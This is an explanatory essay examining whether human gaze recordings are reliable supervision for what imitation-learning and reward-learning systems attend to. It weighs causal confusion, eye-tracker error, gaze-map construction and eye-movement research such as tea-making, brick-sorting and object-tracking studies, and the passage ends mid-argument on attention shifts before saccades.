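# How reliable is human gaze as supervision for what an AI system should attend to?

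## What gaze supervision is and what it assumes

Gaze supervision uses recorded or predicted human eye positions to teach an AI system what to attend to. A person plays a game, drives a simulated car or steers a robot arm while an eye tracker records where they look, and developers train the system on both the recording and the person's actions. It rests on the assumption that people look at what matters for the task.

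The usual example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. A neural network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera sits inside the car, so the images show both the road and a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns to brake when the lamp is on will match the recordings as well as one that learns to brake for pedestrians. But it will fail when it drives the car itself, because the lamp stays off until the brake is pressed.

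One remedy is to mask the dashboard out of the images, but someone must first know that the lamp is the problem. A record of the driver's gaze might show this. If the driver looked at the pedestrian before each stop and rarely at the lamp, the gaze data support the pedestrian rule. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), whose method *GABRIL* uses gaze to train game-playing and driving systems, retell the example with a traffic light as the true reason for braking. They point out that asking an expert to explain every decision would be impractical, whereas people move their eyes anyway.

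### Learning from demonstrations and judgements

Imitation learning trains a system to act from human demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the demonstrations become N pairs, each made up of an observation o and the action a that the person took. Training adjusts the policy π, the function that turns observations into actions, so as to make the average error small:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

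Here ℓ measures how far the predicted action is from the demonstrated one. The formula does not account for what a correct prediction is based on.

Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on a feature that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not a reason to take it. Ordinary testing tends to miss this fault because the demonstrations held back for testing contain the same correlation. It appears once the policy acts for itself and its actions affect what it sees. De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by printing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the policy trained with the number predicted held-back demonstrations better than the one trained without it, but scored lower when it played. They also reprint driving results from a simulated city, in which a policy that received the car's past positions fitted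 the held-back data better but averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38 for a policy without that history.

Larger models still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robot policies that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Some researchers blame a mismatch between training and deployment conditions and don't consider the problem causal. Whichever explanation is right, each case has so far needed either its own fix or repeated, expensive queries to the expert.

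Reward learning uses human behaviour or judgements to infer a score, which a system is then trained to raise. One version looks for a score that ranks the demonstrated actions highest. In another, a person watches two behaviours and picks the better one. The choice does not reveal which feature decided it, which is another form of the brake-light ambiguity. In their survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) suggest that gaze recorded during the judgement might help to explain the choice.

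### How the eye samples a scene

People have to move their eyes because they see fine detail in only a small part of the visual field. The fovea, the centre of the retina, covers roughly the central 2 degrees, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly sharpness drops outside the fovea in 35 young adults. At 2.5 degrees from the point of gaze, the smallest symbol they could make out was typically about 2.5 times the size that counts as normal for central vision. At 15 degrees, it was about 16 times that size.

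Peripheral vision is limited by crowding as well as blur. In crowding, neighbouring objects make an object hard to recognise, and the effect gets worse towards the edge of vision (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020, *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*). Near the edge, people see something more like a texture, with an overall impression of an area but little access to the separate things in it.

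The eye takes in a scene through fixations and saccades. A fixation is a brief period, typically 200 to 300 milliseconds, in which the eye rests on one place. A saccade is the rapid movement between two fixations, at up to 500 degrees per second, during which people see poorly. These are working definitions. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers for *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* and got a wide range of definitions, some based on how the eye moves and some on what the movement is for.

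Overt attention is attending to something by looking at it. Covert attention is attending to something without looking at it, as when a driver watches the car in front and notices a cyclist at the kerb. Demšar and Çöltekin (2017) note in *Quantifying gaze and mouse interactions on spatial visual interfaces* that eye trackers capture mainly overt attention. A recording of the driver's gaze may therefore not show that the driver noticed the cyclist.

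### What an eye tracker records

Most current eye trackers film the eye, and software estimates the direction of gaze from the images. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this is an estimate, even though it looks like a direct measurement. A tracker fixed to a monitor gives a position on the screen, and a head-mounted one gives a position in the video from a camera on the wearer's head. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of robot demonstrations, includes gaze recorded at 300 samples per second. Each sample has a time, a pair of coordinates and which robot camera the operator had on screen.

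Fixations are not in this raw stream. An algorithm finds them afterwards, and different settings can change both their number and their length.

Eye trackers also record the gaze point with some error. Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*, put the typical error of the video-based trackers in their laboratory at about half a degree, and report errors of 1.73 to 3.37 degrees for wearable trackers in one study. The drivers in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' study sat 65 cm from a 23.8-inch monitor. One degree at that distance is a little over 1 cm, so the fovea covers a patch just over 2 cm wide and a half-degree error shifts the recorded point by about 6 mm. A distant traffic light in a driving simulator can easily be smaller than 6 mm.

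### From gaze points to a gaze map

A gaze point marks a single pixel, which is too little to train on. Researchers turn the points into a gaze map, an image-shaped grid of weights, by placing a Gaussian (a bell-shaped spread of weight) on each one. Its width allows for tracker error and the size of the fovea.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also add hills from neighbouring video frames. A gaze point j frames away gets a weight of α to the power |j|, with α set to 0.7 for Atari games, so a point three frames away counts about 0.34. They include earlier frames because players remember what they have just looked at, and later frames because the eyes often land on things that are about to matter. They can use later frames because training happens after the recording is complete. A fixation builds up weight because it lasts several frames, while a saccade leaves almost none. They then rescale the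 map to run from 0 to 1.

Pani and colleagues' robot policy divides each image into patches, so they also add up the weight inside each patch and divide it by the image's total, which makes the patch weights sum to 1. Two objects can both have the maximum weight on a scale from 0 to 1, but with a fixed total, more weight on one leaves less for the other. A stray glance gets all the weight if it is the only glance in the time window.

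Either way, the map drops most of the timing, such as whether the driver looked at the pedestrian before or after the mirror. It also marks places but not properties, so weight on a traffic light does not indicate that the colour is the relevant property. Some misleading inputs are not in the image at all. If a policy receives the car's speed as a number and learns that a stopped car stays stopped, no gaze map can mark that number as irrelevant.

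The trained system usually runs without gaze data. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) therefore classifies gaze as privileged information, which is available to the learner only during training.

### What "attend" means in a machine

To train a model's attention towards a gaze map, developers need a quantity in the model to compare with the map. They have used several, and these can give conflicting results.

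One way to measure a network's attention is by the strength of its activations. An image-processing network turns a picture into a stack of smaller grids of numbers, and the size of the numbers at each position indicates how strongly the network responds there. Banayeeanzade and colleagues average those sizes across the stack and treat the average as attention.

Transformers have a component called attention, which gives each image patch a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and mixes information from the patches in those proportions. Pani and colleagues supervise these weights in a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A transformer computes such weights many times, so developers must choose which layer's weights to use. Pani and colleagues used the last layer that combines the instruction with the images. Earlier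 layers have already passed information between patches by that stage, so a patch's weight does not exactly measure how much the model relies on that part of the scene.

The remaining approach is to interfere with the image and watch the output. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, blur a region S and compute

r(S) = error with S blurred − error with the clean image

where the error is the policy's error in predicting the demonstrated action. A large r(S) means that the prediction suffers without the region. This comes closest to what causal confusion is about, though it has weaknesses of its own. Blurred images are unlike anything in the training data, and if two regions carry the same information, blurring just one of them may change little.

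These measures gave quite different results for the same robot policy. Zhu and colleagues had annotators draw boxes around the regions that mattered at each moment of four precision tasks, such as plugging in a connector. The boxes contained 16.3% of the policy's total attention weight, compared with 40.3% of the total in a map learned from the effects of blurring. The policy's actions therefore seem to have depended on the right regions considerably more than its attention weights suggested.

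Earlier work on transformers supports the same conclusion. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two results from 2019: Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly weighted inputs often changed little. Similarly, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Interpretability* that a robot policy's attention weights indicate a focus but do not establish that the action needs it. Conversely, in tests of models that answer questions about pictures, *Where To Look?* (2026) reports image patches that strongly affected the answer but did not consistently lie on the object in question.

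Gaze supervision can make a model's attention map resemble a human gaze map while the model's decisions still depend on something else. For example, an attention map that highlights a pedestrian is weak evidence that a self-driving car will stop for one.

### The argument in six premises

The case for gaze supervision, spelled out, needs all of the following.

1. Relevance: people doing a task look at what it needs.
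2. Attention: where they look is where they take in information.
3. Competence: the person's selection is worth copying.
4. Recording: the data show where the eye really pointed.
5. Transfer: what a person must look at is what the machine must use.
6. Training: the method passes this on without adding harm.

Papers on gaze supervision tend to state the relevance premise but not the other premises. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that neuroscience studies support it, citing among others a 1998 model by Itti, Koch and Niebur. That model computes how much each place in an image stands out by colour, brightness and orientation, regardless of what the viewer is doing, so it is poor support for a claim about tasks. Better evidence comes from studies that tracked people's eyes during real activities.

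The premise that gaze shows attention fails in both directions. A driver can notice a cyclist without looking at them, and a driver deep in a phone conversation may look straight at a red light and miss it. Whether people attend to the place they fixate is still an open question in eye-tracking research, and Hooge and colleagues use it as their example of a debated assumption.

Developers usually screen for competence by looking at results. Banayeeanzade and colleagues, for example, kept only drives that reached the end without a collision, and discarded episodes in which the driver was distracted. This selects people who drive well but doesn't directly check whether they looked in the best places, and some may have driven well in spite of where they looked.

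The most technical premise is that gaze is recorded accurately. A constant offset of a centimetre on the screen can cause a look at a pedestrian to be recorded as a look at the lamp post beside them.

It is not obvious that human gaze transfers to a network, because the two take in images differently. Zhang and colleagues argue that gaze is informative because human eyes have poor resolution outside the fovea, so people learn to move them to the right place at the right time. But a camera image has the same resolution everywhere. A network can read a traffic light without pointing anything at it, and it may benefit from the road edges, which human drivers handle with peripheral vision and seldom look at directly. People may also see detail that the network can't. The Atari players in the GABRIL study saw the game full-screen, while the network received a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, in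 which some of what the players were looking at may have been barely visible.

Many methods train on gaze by adding a gaze loss, an extra term that penalises the model when its internal attention differs from the gaze map. Somebody has to choose how heavily to weight that term, and a heavy weight on a faulty map could do more damage than the shortcut the term was meant to prevent.

A rise in the trained system's score does not show that all six premises hold. Zhu and colleagues improved a robot policy by concentrating its attention on useful regions, without recording any human gaze. So when a method that uses gaze improves performance, part of the gain may come from more concentrated attention and have little to do with where the person looked.

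### False positives and false negatives

A gaze map can contain two kinds of error. A false positive is a place the map marks but the task does not need. For example, if a driver glances down at the dashboard while braking, the map marks the brake light. A false negative is a place the task needs but the map leaves unmarked, such as a pedestrian the driver saw out of the corner of their eye.

Both definitions refer to the task, so even a perfectly accurate recording can contain many errors in this sense. A driver who studies a billboard produces a false positive even if the tracker is working correctly. A tracker offset often produces a false positive and a false negative together, by moving the weight from the pedestrian to the lamp post.

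Errors of the same kind can do different amounts of harm. The billboard has no regular connection with braking, so a policy gains little in training by relying on it. The brake light predicts braking perfectly, so marking it on a gaze map encourages the shortcut that gaze supervision was supposed to prevent. The harm from a false negative depends largely on the method. Some methods only encourage attention to marked places, while others also suppress it elsewhere. With suppression, the policy attends less to an unmarked pedestrian than it would if trained without gaze data.

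### The invariance condition

Banayeeanzade and colleagues put part of the theory into a formula, which they use as the assumption behind a proposition about robust policies:

P(g | do(s,t)) = P(g | do(s,t′))

Here g is the gaze map, s is the state of the factors that a good decision depends on, such as the colour of the traffic light, and t and t′ are two different states of everything else, such as a brake light being on or off. The equation means that changing the irrelevant factors must not change the gaze. P is a probability because even the same driver in the same situation will not look in exactly the same places twice.

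The term do() means that someone sets the factors to these values rather than waiting for them to occur. In ordinary driving, the brake light is lit mostly when there is a reason to stop, and drivers then look at that reason. Their gaze will therefore differ between lit and unlit moments even if nobody glances at the lamp. To test the condition, an experimenter would have to switch the lamp on and off independently of the brakes, keep the traffic the same, and compare where drivers look. De Haan and colleagues propose the same manipulation for actions, setting the lamp by hand and checking whether the driver brakes differently.

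The condition is demanding, because any distraction breaks it. GABRIL calls it an ideal case and concedes that confounding factors distract even experts. The condition is also incomplete, because gaze can satisfy it and still be useless. A driver who checks the lamp's corner of the dashboard every few seconds, whether or not the lamp is lit, meets the condition exactly and fills the map with false positives. So does a driver who stares at the bonnet for the whole journey and never looks at the traffic light. The formula limits what may influence gaze, but only observing people at work can settle whether they look at the things a task requires.

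## When people look at what a task requires

The Russian scientist Alfred Yarbus, whose book on eye movements appeared in English in 1967, made famous the idea that a task controls where people look. He recorded one person's gaze on Ilya Repin's painting *They Did Not Expect Him*, which shows a revolutionary coming home to his family from exile. The person viewed it seven times for three minutes each, first freely and then after being told, for example, to give the people's ages or remember their clothes. The pattern of fixations changed markedly with the instruction.

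Results from one observer are weak evidence, so Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people and no time limit. When estimating how long the visitor had been away, people spent more than half of their viewing time on him. When estimating ages, they almost ignored the furniture. With no particular task, they spent about a third of their time on the background. One weakness is that everyone did the tasks in the same order in a single session, so people judging the visitor's absence were also seeing the painting for the seventh time.

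Pictures are an awkward test of the relevance premise. Nobody can say where a person needs to look to judge how long a man in a picture has been away, so there is no standard to compare the gaze with, as Fačevicová and colleagues acknowledge. Practical tasks are better tests because an onlooker can see what they involve. For example, anyone who fills a kettle has to deal with the lid, the tap and the water.

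### Making tea and sandwiches

The classic study of this kind is Land, Mennie and Rusted's *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities* (1999). Three people each made a cup of tea in a small university kitchen while a head-mounted camera filmed both the scene and the eye. The participants had seen the kitchen once, but the researchers had since moved the kettle, teapot and other things, so the participants had to search for each one. Making the tea took about four minutes, and the researchers analysed the video frame by frame.

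They divided each session into object-related actions, meaning everything the eyes and hands do with one object before moving to the next. A typical action lasted about three seconds and took about seven fixations. During these actions gaze rarely left the object in use, and fewer than 5% of fixations fell on irrelevant parts of the scene. One example was a glance at a sink tidy on the way to fill the kettle. Two other fixations that at first looked irrelevant were on the spot where the video showed the person putting down the kettle lid.

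The 5% figure seems to describe periods when people were handling something. While searching, they looked at many objects they never used, and one person looked out the window twice while waiting for the tap water to warm up. A gaze map made from the whole session would therefore contain more false positives than the 5% figure suggests.

Land and colleagues saw very few cases in which an object seemed to attract the eye just by being big or bright. Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues (2011), in *Eye guidance in natural vision*, likewise conclude that gaze in natural tasks follows clear principles that no one would have expected from studies of picture viewing.

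*Eye movements in natural behavior* (Hayhoe and Ballard, 2005) shows a similar result for one person making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, whose fixations almost all landed on objects the task involved. The review reports the same for driving, walking and sports. But the share of looks at irrelevant objects varies between tasks. *Coordinating vision and action in natural behaviour* found more of these looks in tea-making than in sandwich-making, and the need to walk around the room did not account for the difference.

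Distraction also raises the share of looks that go to irrelevant objects. Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks*, had 25 people make tea and a jam sandwich while counting backwards from 357, by ones during one task and by threes during the other. People looked at irrelevant objects more when counting by threes, even excluding the time spent waiting for the kettle. Because everyone counted during both tasks, the study does not show how much counting by ones disturbed their gaze.

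### How far the eye runs ahead of the hand

In Land and colleagues' recordings, the eyes reached an object an average of 0.56 seconds before the first sign of the hand moving towards it. The three people's averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.68 seconds. The eyes also moved to the next object about 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished with the current one. Land and colleagues suggest that the brain can store visual information for up to a second and work from it.

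How far the eyes lead the hand depends on the task and on the person's state of mind. Martinez-Cedillo and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 24 people handling objects, which found average leads of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. In their own experiment, they timed two actions in tea-making, pouring the water and adding the milk. The eyes reached the object only 0.18 seconds before the hand touched it when people counted by ones, and 0.08 seconds before when they counted by threes. The hand arrived first in a sizeable minority of actions when people were counting by threes.

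Because people look to the next object before they finish an action, a gaze map taken only from the end of the action would mark that object and leave out the one in the person's hand. Adding gaze from neighbouring video frames helps only if the window covers this lead of 0.6 seconds, which is 18 frames at 30 frames per second.

### Filling a kettle, fixation by fixation

Land and colleagues identified four functions that a fixation can serve when people handle objects: locating, directing, guiding and checking. Filling a kettle involves all four.

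A locating fixation finds something for later use. While still handling the kettle, the tea-maker may look briefly at the mug or the teapot. A directing fixation comes just before contact and gives the hand a target. The tea-maker looks at the tap before touching it, and looks at the kettle's base before setting the full kettle down on it. The eyes have often moved on by the time of contact, so vision doesn't correct the last part of the movement.

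Guiding usually takes several fixations, on or between two objects as they come together. To fit the lid, the tea-maker looks back and forth between the lid and the opening until they line up. Checking means watching something, such as the water level in the kettle, until it reaches the right state. These fixations can be very long because the tea-maker has to wait.

The four functions affect a gaze map differently. Fixations that direct or guide a movement mark places needed for that movement. A locating fixation on the mug marks something needed to make the tea but not to fill the kettle. It counts as a false positive if the developers are training the system on the single movement, but not if they are training it on the whole job.

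Many fixations had no clear function. One participant made 80 fixations while filling the kettle and switching it on. The researchers could match 32 of them to one of the four functions, and about 25 more seemed to be more loosely connected to the task. In most of the others, the participant was exploring parts of objects that played no direct role in the action. So nearly all fixations can land on relevant objects even when fewer than half have an identifiable use. This matters little if a robot only has to learn that the kettle is important, but much more if it has to learn where to grip it.

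### What people do without looking

People rarely looked at their own hands, and once they were holding an object they seldom looked at it again. One tea-maker kept a hand on the cold tap for about ten seconds and adjusted the flow several times while watching only the water. The same person lifted the lid off the teapot while looking around the room. Because touch supplied the information that vision would otherwise have provided, the tap and the lid would be false negatives on a gaze map.

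People may also look less at things they are already sure about. In *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements*, Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues (2012) found that drivers in a virtual car monitored the speedometer more closely when their speed was more uncertain, but only if speed also mattered to their task. This suggests that gaze partly reflects a need for fresh information. A driver who is confident about the car's speed may rarely look at the speedometer, even when speed is important.

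### Looking at places where nothing is yet

Sometimes people need to look at a place rather than an object. In a 2001 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people picked up a bar, moved it around an obstacle to touch a switch, and put it back. According to the Flanagan Lab's *Eye-hand coordination during object manipulation*, their gaze went to the grasp point, the tip of the bar, the obstacle, the switch and the landing surface. It reached each place before the hand but tended to leave at about the same time as the hand, whereas the tea-makers' gaze left early. People looked slightly to one side of the obstacle, apparently at the point the tip of the bar had to go round.

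In a more extreme case, Hayhoe and Ballard describe how cricket batsmen look at the spot where the ball is about to bounce. They need that spot to judge the shot, but in the video frame it is only bare ground. A system that processes one frame at a time may have nothing there to learn from.

Walking is a harder test because several things matter at once and the walker touches none of them. In *Task and context determine where you look*, Rothkopf, Ballard and Hayhoe (2007) had people follow a path through a virtual scene while approaching some objects and avoiding others. Where people looked on an object depended so closely on what they were doing with it that the researchers could predict the task from the fixations. A model based on how much each part of the scene stands out did not predict where people looked.

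### A fixation gives a place, not a property

Someone who looks at a brick may be checking its height, its colour or its position. Triesch, Ballard and colleagues (2003), in *What you see is what you need*, tested how much the purpose of a look matters. Wearing a virtual reality helmet, each of 59 people picked up bricks that were 8 or 10 cm tall and sorted them onto two conveyor belts. In one move out of ten, the computer changed the brick's height while the person was carrying it. The researchers did not mention this beforehand, saying only that the software was new and asking people to report anything unusual. Each person followed one of three sorting rules.

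| Sorting rule | When height matters | Reported no change during the task | Reported no change in a questionnaire afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take bricks from front to back, all to the near belt | Never | 88% | 53% |
| Take tall bricks first, all to the near belt | When choosing a brick | 45% | 27% |
| Take tall bricks first, tall to the near belt and short to the far belt | When choosing and when placing | 5% | 5% |

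The groups did not differ significantly in where they were looking when the brick changed, or in how long they looked at it while putting it down. Some people missed a change even while their eyes were following the brick. Triesch and colleagues conclude that people take in a property only when the task requires it, and that they often miss a change in height even if they needed to know the height a second earlier.

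The experiment has two limitations. The gap between the two right-hand columns shows that some people noticed changes but did not mention them, in some cases because they thought them unimportant. The researchers also could not rule out that the more complicated rules made people more alert in general. Neither limitation affects the finding that the gaze recordings looked much the same whether or not people were using the brick's height.

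A gaze map would therefore mark the brick under all three rules, although a correct policy should use its height under the third rule and ignore it under the first. A policy could still be causally confused within the marked area. Suppose every tall brick in the demonstrations was red. The policy could learn to sort by colour while attending exactly where the person looked, and a gaze loss would not penalise it.

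### Can gaze reveal the task?

If the task shapes gaze, it should be possible to infer the task from a gaze recording. Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested this in 2012. They had people view photographs for ten seconds each while doing one of four tasks, then gave a computer classifier summary features of the eye movements, such as the number of fixations and their average length. The classifier identified the photograph and the viewer more often than chance, but not the task, where chance was 25%. Human judges who saw the recorded eye paths also failed to identify the task.

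Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed the same data with a different classifier and got 34.1% of the tasks right. They also ran a new experiment with Yarbus's seven questions and 15 scenes, and got 24.2% right, compared with 14.3% for guessing. *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* also reports success on the 2012 data, using more powerful algorithms.

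Fačevicová and colleagues did considerably better with their 144 viewers. A simple classifier identified which of seven tasks a viewer was doing with 51.7% accuracy, using the share of time the viewer spent on each of seven regions of Repin's painting. Accuracy was 54.4% with actual viewing times instead of shares. Using a single painting and meaningful regions, such as "man" and "furniture", probably helped. The fixed order of the tasks may also have helped, since people spent less time on the last one.

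Yarbus was right that the task affects where people look, even in a still picture. But this is weaker support for gaze supervision than it may seem, because a classifier could tell two tasks apart just because people look at different useless things, or fail to because both tasks require looking at the same places. Fačevicová and colleagues' classifier often mistook the clothes task for the ages task, and both require looking at the people. Similarly, the brick-sorters' gaze hardly differed between the three rules, yet it worked well enough under each.

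### Where the premise is strongest

The best support for the relevance premise comes from tasks where the objects are in plain view and the person handles them one after another. When objects are hidden, people have to search, and they look at many things they don't need. When people do two things at once, the link between gaze and action weakens. For example, one person making tea put the top on the milk with one hand while swirling the teapot with the other, and looked back and forth between the two. Handling the objects matters because it gives the eyes a definite next target and gives researchers an independent record of what the person needed.

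Someone who steers a robot arm while watching a screen comes close to these conditions, though they handle the objects only through the arm. A driver in traffic has to watch several moving things at once without touching any of them, so the kitchen results are a poor guide to how complete a driver's gaze map will be.

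## Attending without looking and looking without noticing

An onlooker has little evidence of what a driver has noticed except the driver's eyes. In such tasks, gaze supervision relies heavily on the attention premise, that people take in information from the place they look at. The premise fails when people use things they never look at, which leaves false negatives on the gaze map. It also fails when they look at something and take nothing in.

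Scientists have known about the first failure, attending without looking, since the nineteenth century. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* (MacInnes, Jóhannesson and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration by the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. He stared at a pinhole of light in a dark room while attending to a region to one side. When a flash lit the room, he could recognise letters in that region, but letters elsewhere were a blur.

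### Shifting attention while the eyes stay still

Posner, Snyder and Davidson measured the effect in *Attention and the Detection of Signals* (1980). In one experiment, 12 volunteers looked at the centre of a screen, where either a plus sign or an arrow pointing left or right appeared. About a second later, a letter appeared 7 degrees to one side, and the volunteer pressed a key as soon as they saw it. The letter appeared on the side the arrow pointed to 80% of the time, and was equally likely to appear on either side after a plus sign. There was only one key, so the arrow could not help volunteers choose which response to prepare.

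People took an average of 266 milliseconds to respond after a plus sign. They were 17 milliseconds faster (249) when the letter appeared on the side they expected, and 31 milliseconds slower (297) when it appeared on the other side. Some cues also indicated which letter was likely to appear, but this made no real difference, so the benefit came from knowing where to attend and not from having more information in general.

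Posner and colleagues did not track eye movements in every experiment, relying instead on an earlier one with the same method, in which people's eyes moved by more than a degree on fewer than 4% of trials. An eye tracker would therefore have recorded much the same steady gaze at the centre whether people were attending to the left or the right. The letter appeared on an empty screen, where anyone would have seen it sooner or later. The experiment shows that attention can move away from the point of gaze, but not how often people rely on this in ordinary work.

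People can also attend to just one of two things that both lie at the point of gaze. Heyman, Montemayor and Grisanzio (2017), in *Dissociating Attention and Eye Movements in a Quantitative Analysis of Attention Allocation*, showed people two rows of three digits, one above the other, for just long enough to add up one row. When the rows were a third of a degree apart, people who looked at the same spot got the top row right on some trials and the bottom row right on others. When the rows were 15 degrees apart, getting a row right depended on where they looked. A third of a degree is less than the typical error of a laboratory eye tracker, but even a perfect tracker would not have revealed which row a person was adding up here.

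People can make a whole decision without looking at any of the options. In *Rhythmic sampling of multiple decision alternatives in the human brain* by Siems, Cao and colleagues (2026), 20 people kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while three striped patches appeared around it for two and a half seconds. They had to choose the patch with the strongest or the weakest contrast, and were told which only after the first second. The researchers tracked each person's attention from patch to patch by measuring the brain's magnetic fields. On correct trials, people had attended to the best patch more often. A gaze map would mark the blank centre of the screen instead of the patches.

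In all these experiments, though, the researchers either told people to keep their eyes still or showed the display too briefly for them to look around. A demonstrator playing a game or driving a car can look anywhere, so we might expect them to look at whatever they are attending to.

### Watching several things by looking between them

When people have several moving things to follow, they often look at none of them. Psychologists study this with multiple object tracking, in which identical dots drift around a screen and the viewer tracks a few of them. *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* (Hyönä, Li and Oksama, 2019) reviews the eye-tracking studies, starting with Fehd and Seiffert (2008). In that study, viewers tracked one or three dots out of eight for three seconds and could move their eyes freely. With one target, gaze was closest to that target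 96% of the time. With three targets, it was closest to the centre of the triangle they formed 65.7% of the time, and closest to each target only 8.5% of the time. Fehd and Seiffert analysed only trials in which the viewer tracked the targets correctly, so the viewers must have had information about dots they were not looking at.

Suppose each of three targets is 6 degrees from the centre of the triangle, and the viewer looks exactly at the centre. A gaze map places a Gaussian there, and a point d degrees away gets the weight

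w(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is the width of the Gaussian. If σ is 2 degrees, the centre has a weight of 1 and each target has a weight of about 0.01. A dot that the viewer is meant to ignore, passing 1 degree from the centre, gets 0.88. The map marks the irrelevant dot and leaves out all three targets. Widening the Gaussian to 6 degrees raises the targets to 0.61, but it also raises the irrelevant dot to 0.99. The centre gets the most weight at any width.

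Adding gaze from neighbouring video frames would include some glances at the targets, since Fehd and Seiffert's viewers switched between the centre and a target about six times per trial. But the dots moved at 15 degrees per second, so in a 30-frame-per-second video, a glance from three frames earlier would mark a spot about 1.5 degrees from the dot's current position. Even a direct look tends to land slightly behind a moving target. Gaze trailed the moving dots by about 100 milliseconds in experiments by Lukavský and Děchtěrenko, which Hyönä and colleagues cite.

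The 65.7% figure makes centre-looking seem more precise than it was. Fehd and Seiffert assigned each moment of gaze to the nearest candidate, and on average the eyes were 4.1 degrees from the centre of the triangle. In a second experiment, they also counted only gaze that fell within areas 0.6 degrees in size. With four targets, viewers spent 4% of the time on the centre and 0.9% on each target, so most of the time they were looking at neither. With areas of 5 degrees, they spent 34.3% of the time on the centre and 31.2% on the four targets combined. Hyönä and colleagues conclude that people look at the targets, combined, about as much as at the centre. A gaze map depends on each target's share at each moment, which is small on all of these measures.

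People also seem to track moving targets better when they look between them than when they look at them. In *An eye movement analysis of multiple object tracking in a realistic environment*, Zelinsky and Neider (2008) had people track identical sharks in an underwater scene. People made more errors the longer they looked at the sharks they were tracking, and fewer the longer they looked at the centre of the group. Difficulty with tracking may have caused them to look at the sharks, because people also make what Hyönä and colleagues call rescue saccades towards a target they are about to lose. But in *Eye movement strategies during attentional tracking*, Fehd (2009) had people use each strategy on purpose, and they tracked better when they looked at the centre. Developers who keep only the most successful demonstrations of such a task may therefore be selecting the recordings in which people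 looked at the fewest targets.

The effect also occurs with stationary targets. Fluharty, Jentzsch and colleagues (2016), in *Eye fixation during multiple object attention is based on a representation*, had people monitor three or five fixed positions where letters kept changing, and report any digit that appeared. People generally held their gaze near the middle of those positions for 2.5 to 6 seconds, and they detected about 80% of the digits. However, the researchers had asked them to find a single natural gaze position, which ruled out looking at each position in turn.

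Objects in real traffic have distinct identities, which helps gaze supervision. The dots and sharks in these displays were identical, so viewers only had to know where the targets were. When each object has its own identity, people strongly prefer to look from one target to the next, presumably to refresh their memory of which object is where. A driver has to know that the cyclist is on the left and the lorry on the right, so a gaze map of driving should leave out fewer of the important objects than the dot experiments suggest. Still, it would be unwise to infer a driver's attention directly from their gaze. *Pursuit tracks chase*, a study of how people spot one moving shape chasing another, concludes that gaze position gives only weak information about how people spread their attention over the shapes they are following.

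### Reading and steering with the edges of vision

One of the best-measured gaps between gaze and attention occurs in reading. The perceptual span is the stretch of text from which a reader gets useful information during one fixation. Psychologists measure it by tracking the eyes and replacing all letters outside a window that moves with the gaze with meaningless ones. They widen the window until people read at their normal speed. For readers of English, the span runs from about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the fixated letter to about 14 or 15 to the right. Readers can identify words only in the nearer half of the right-hand stretch, and beyond that they pick up little more than word lengths.

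The eye is about equally sharp on both sides, so the span's asymmetry must come from attention, which moves ahead in the direction of reading. Readers of Hebrew, which is written from right to left, have a span that extends further to the left.

A Gaussian centred on the fixation doesn't account for this, because it gives a letter 10 places to the left, which the reader isn't using, the same weight as a letter 10 places to the right, which the reader is using. The middle of the English span is 5 or 6 letters to the right of the recorded fixation, and some reward models trained on reading data allow for this offset. Readers also skip about a third of words, mostly short ones, and have often identified them during the previous fixation. A gaze map may therefore leave out the word "not" in a sentence whose meaning depends on it.

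Drivers rely on peripheral vision to steer. In a 1995 simulator study, Land and Horwood hid all of the road except narrow horizontal strips. Drivers steered smoothly at speed only when they could see both a distant strip, which showed the coming curve, and a near one, which showed their position in the lane. Drivers seldom look directly at the road just in front of the car, so they must see the near part with peripheral vision. Summala and colleagues showed in 1996 that drivers, especially experienced ones, could stay in lane for some time on a real road while looking at a display inside the car.

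The near edges of the road are thus a regular false negative in driving data. Drivers use them almost constantly but look at them so rarely that more recordings would not correct the error. Averaging over many drivers reduces errors that differ from driver to driver, but this one is nearly the same for everyone.

### Attention reaches a place before the eyes do

Defenders of gaze supervision can reply that attention and eye movements are closely linked. The classic evidence is a 1996 experiment by Deubel and Schneider, in which people prepared to look at one character in a row. Just before their eyes moved, a letter E or its mirror image appeared briefly at one position in the row, and they had to say which it was. They did well when it appeared where they were about to look and much worse when it appeared even one position away, so their attention had shifted before their eyes moved. If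 this holds generally, people attend to every place they deliberately look at.

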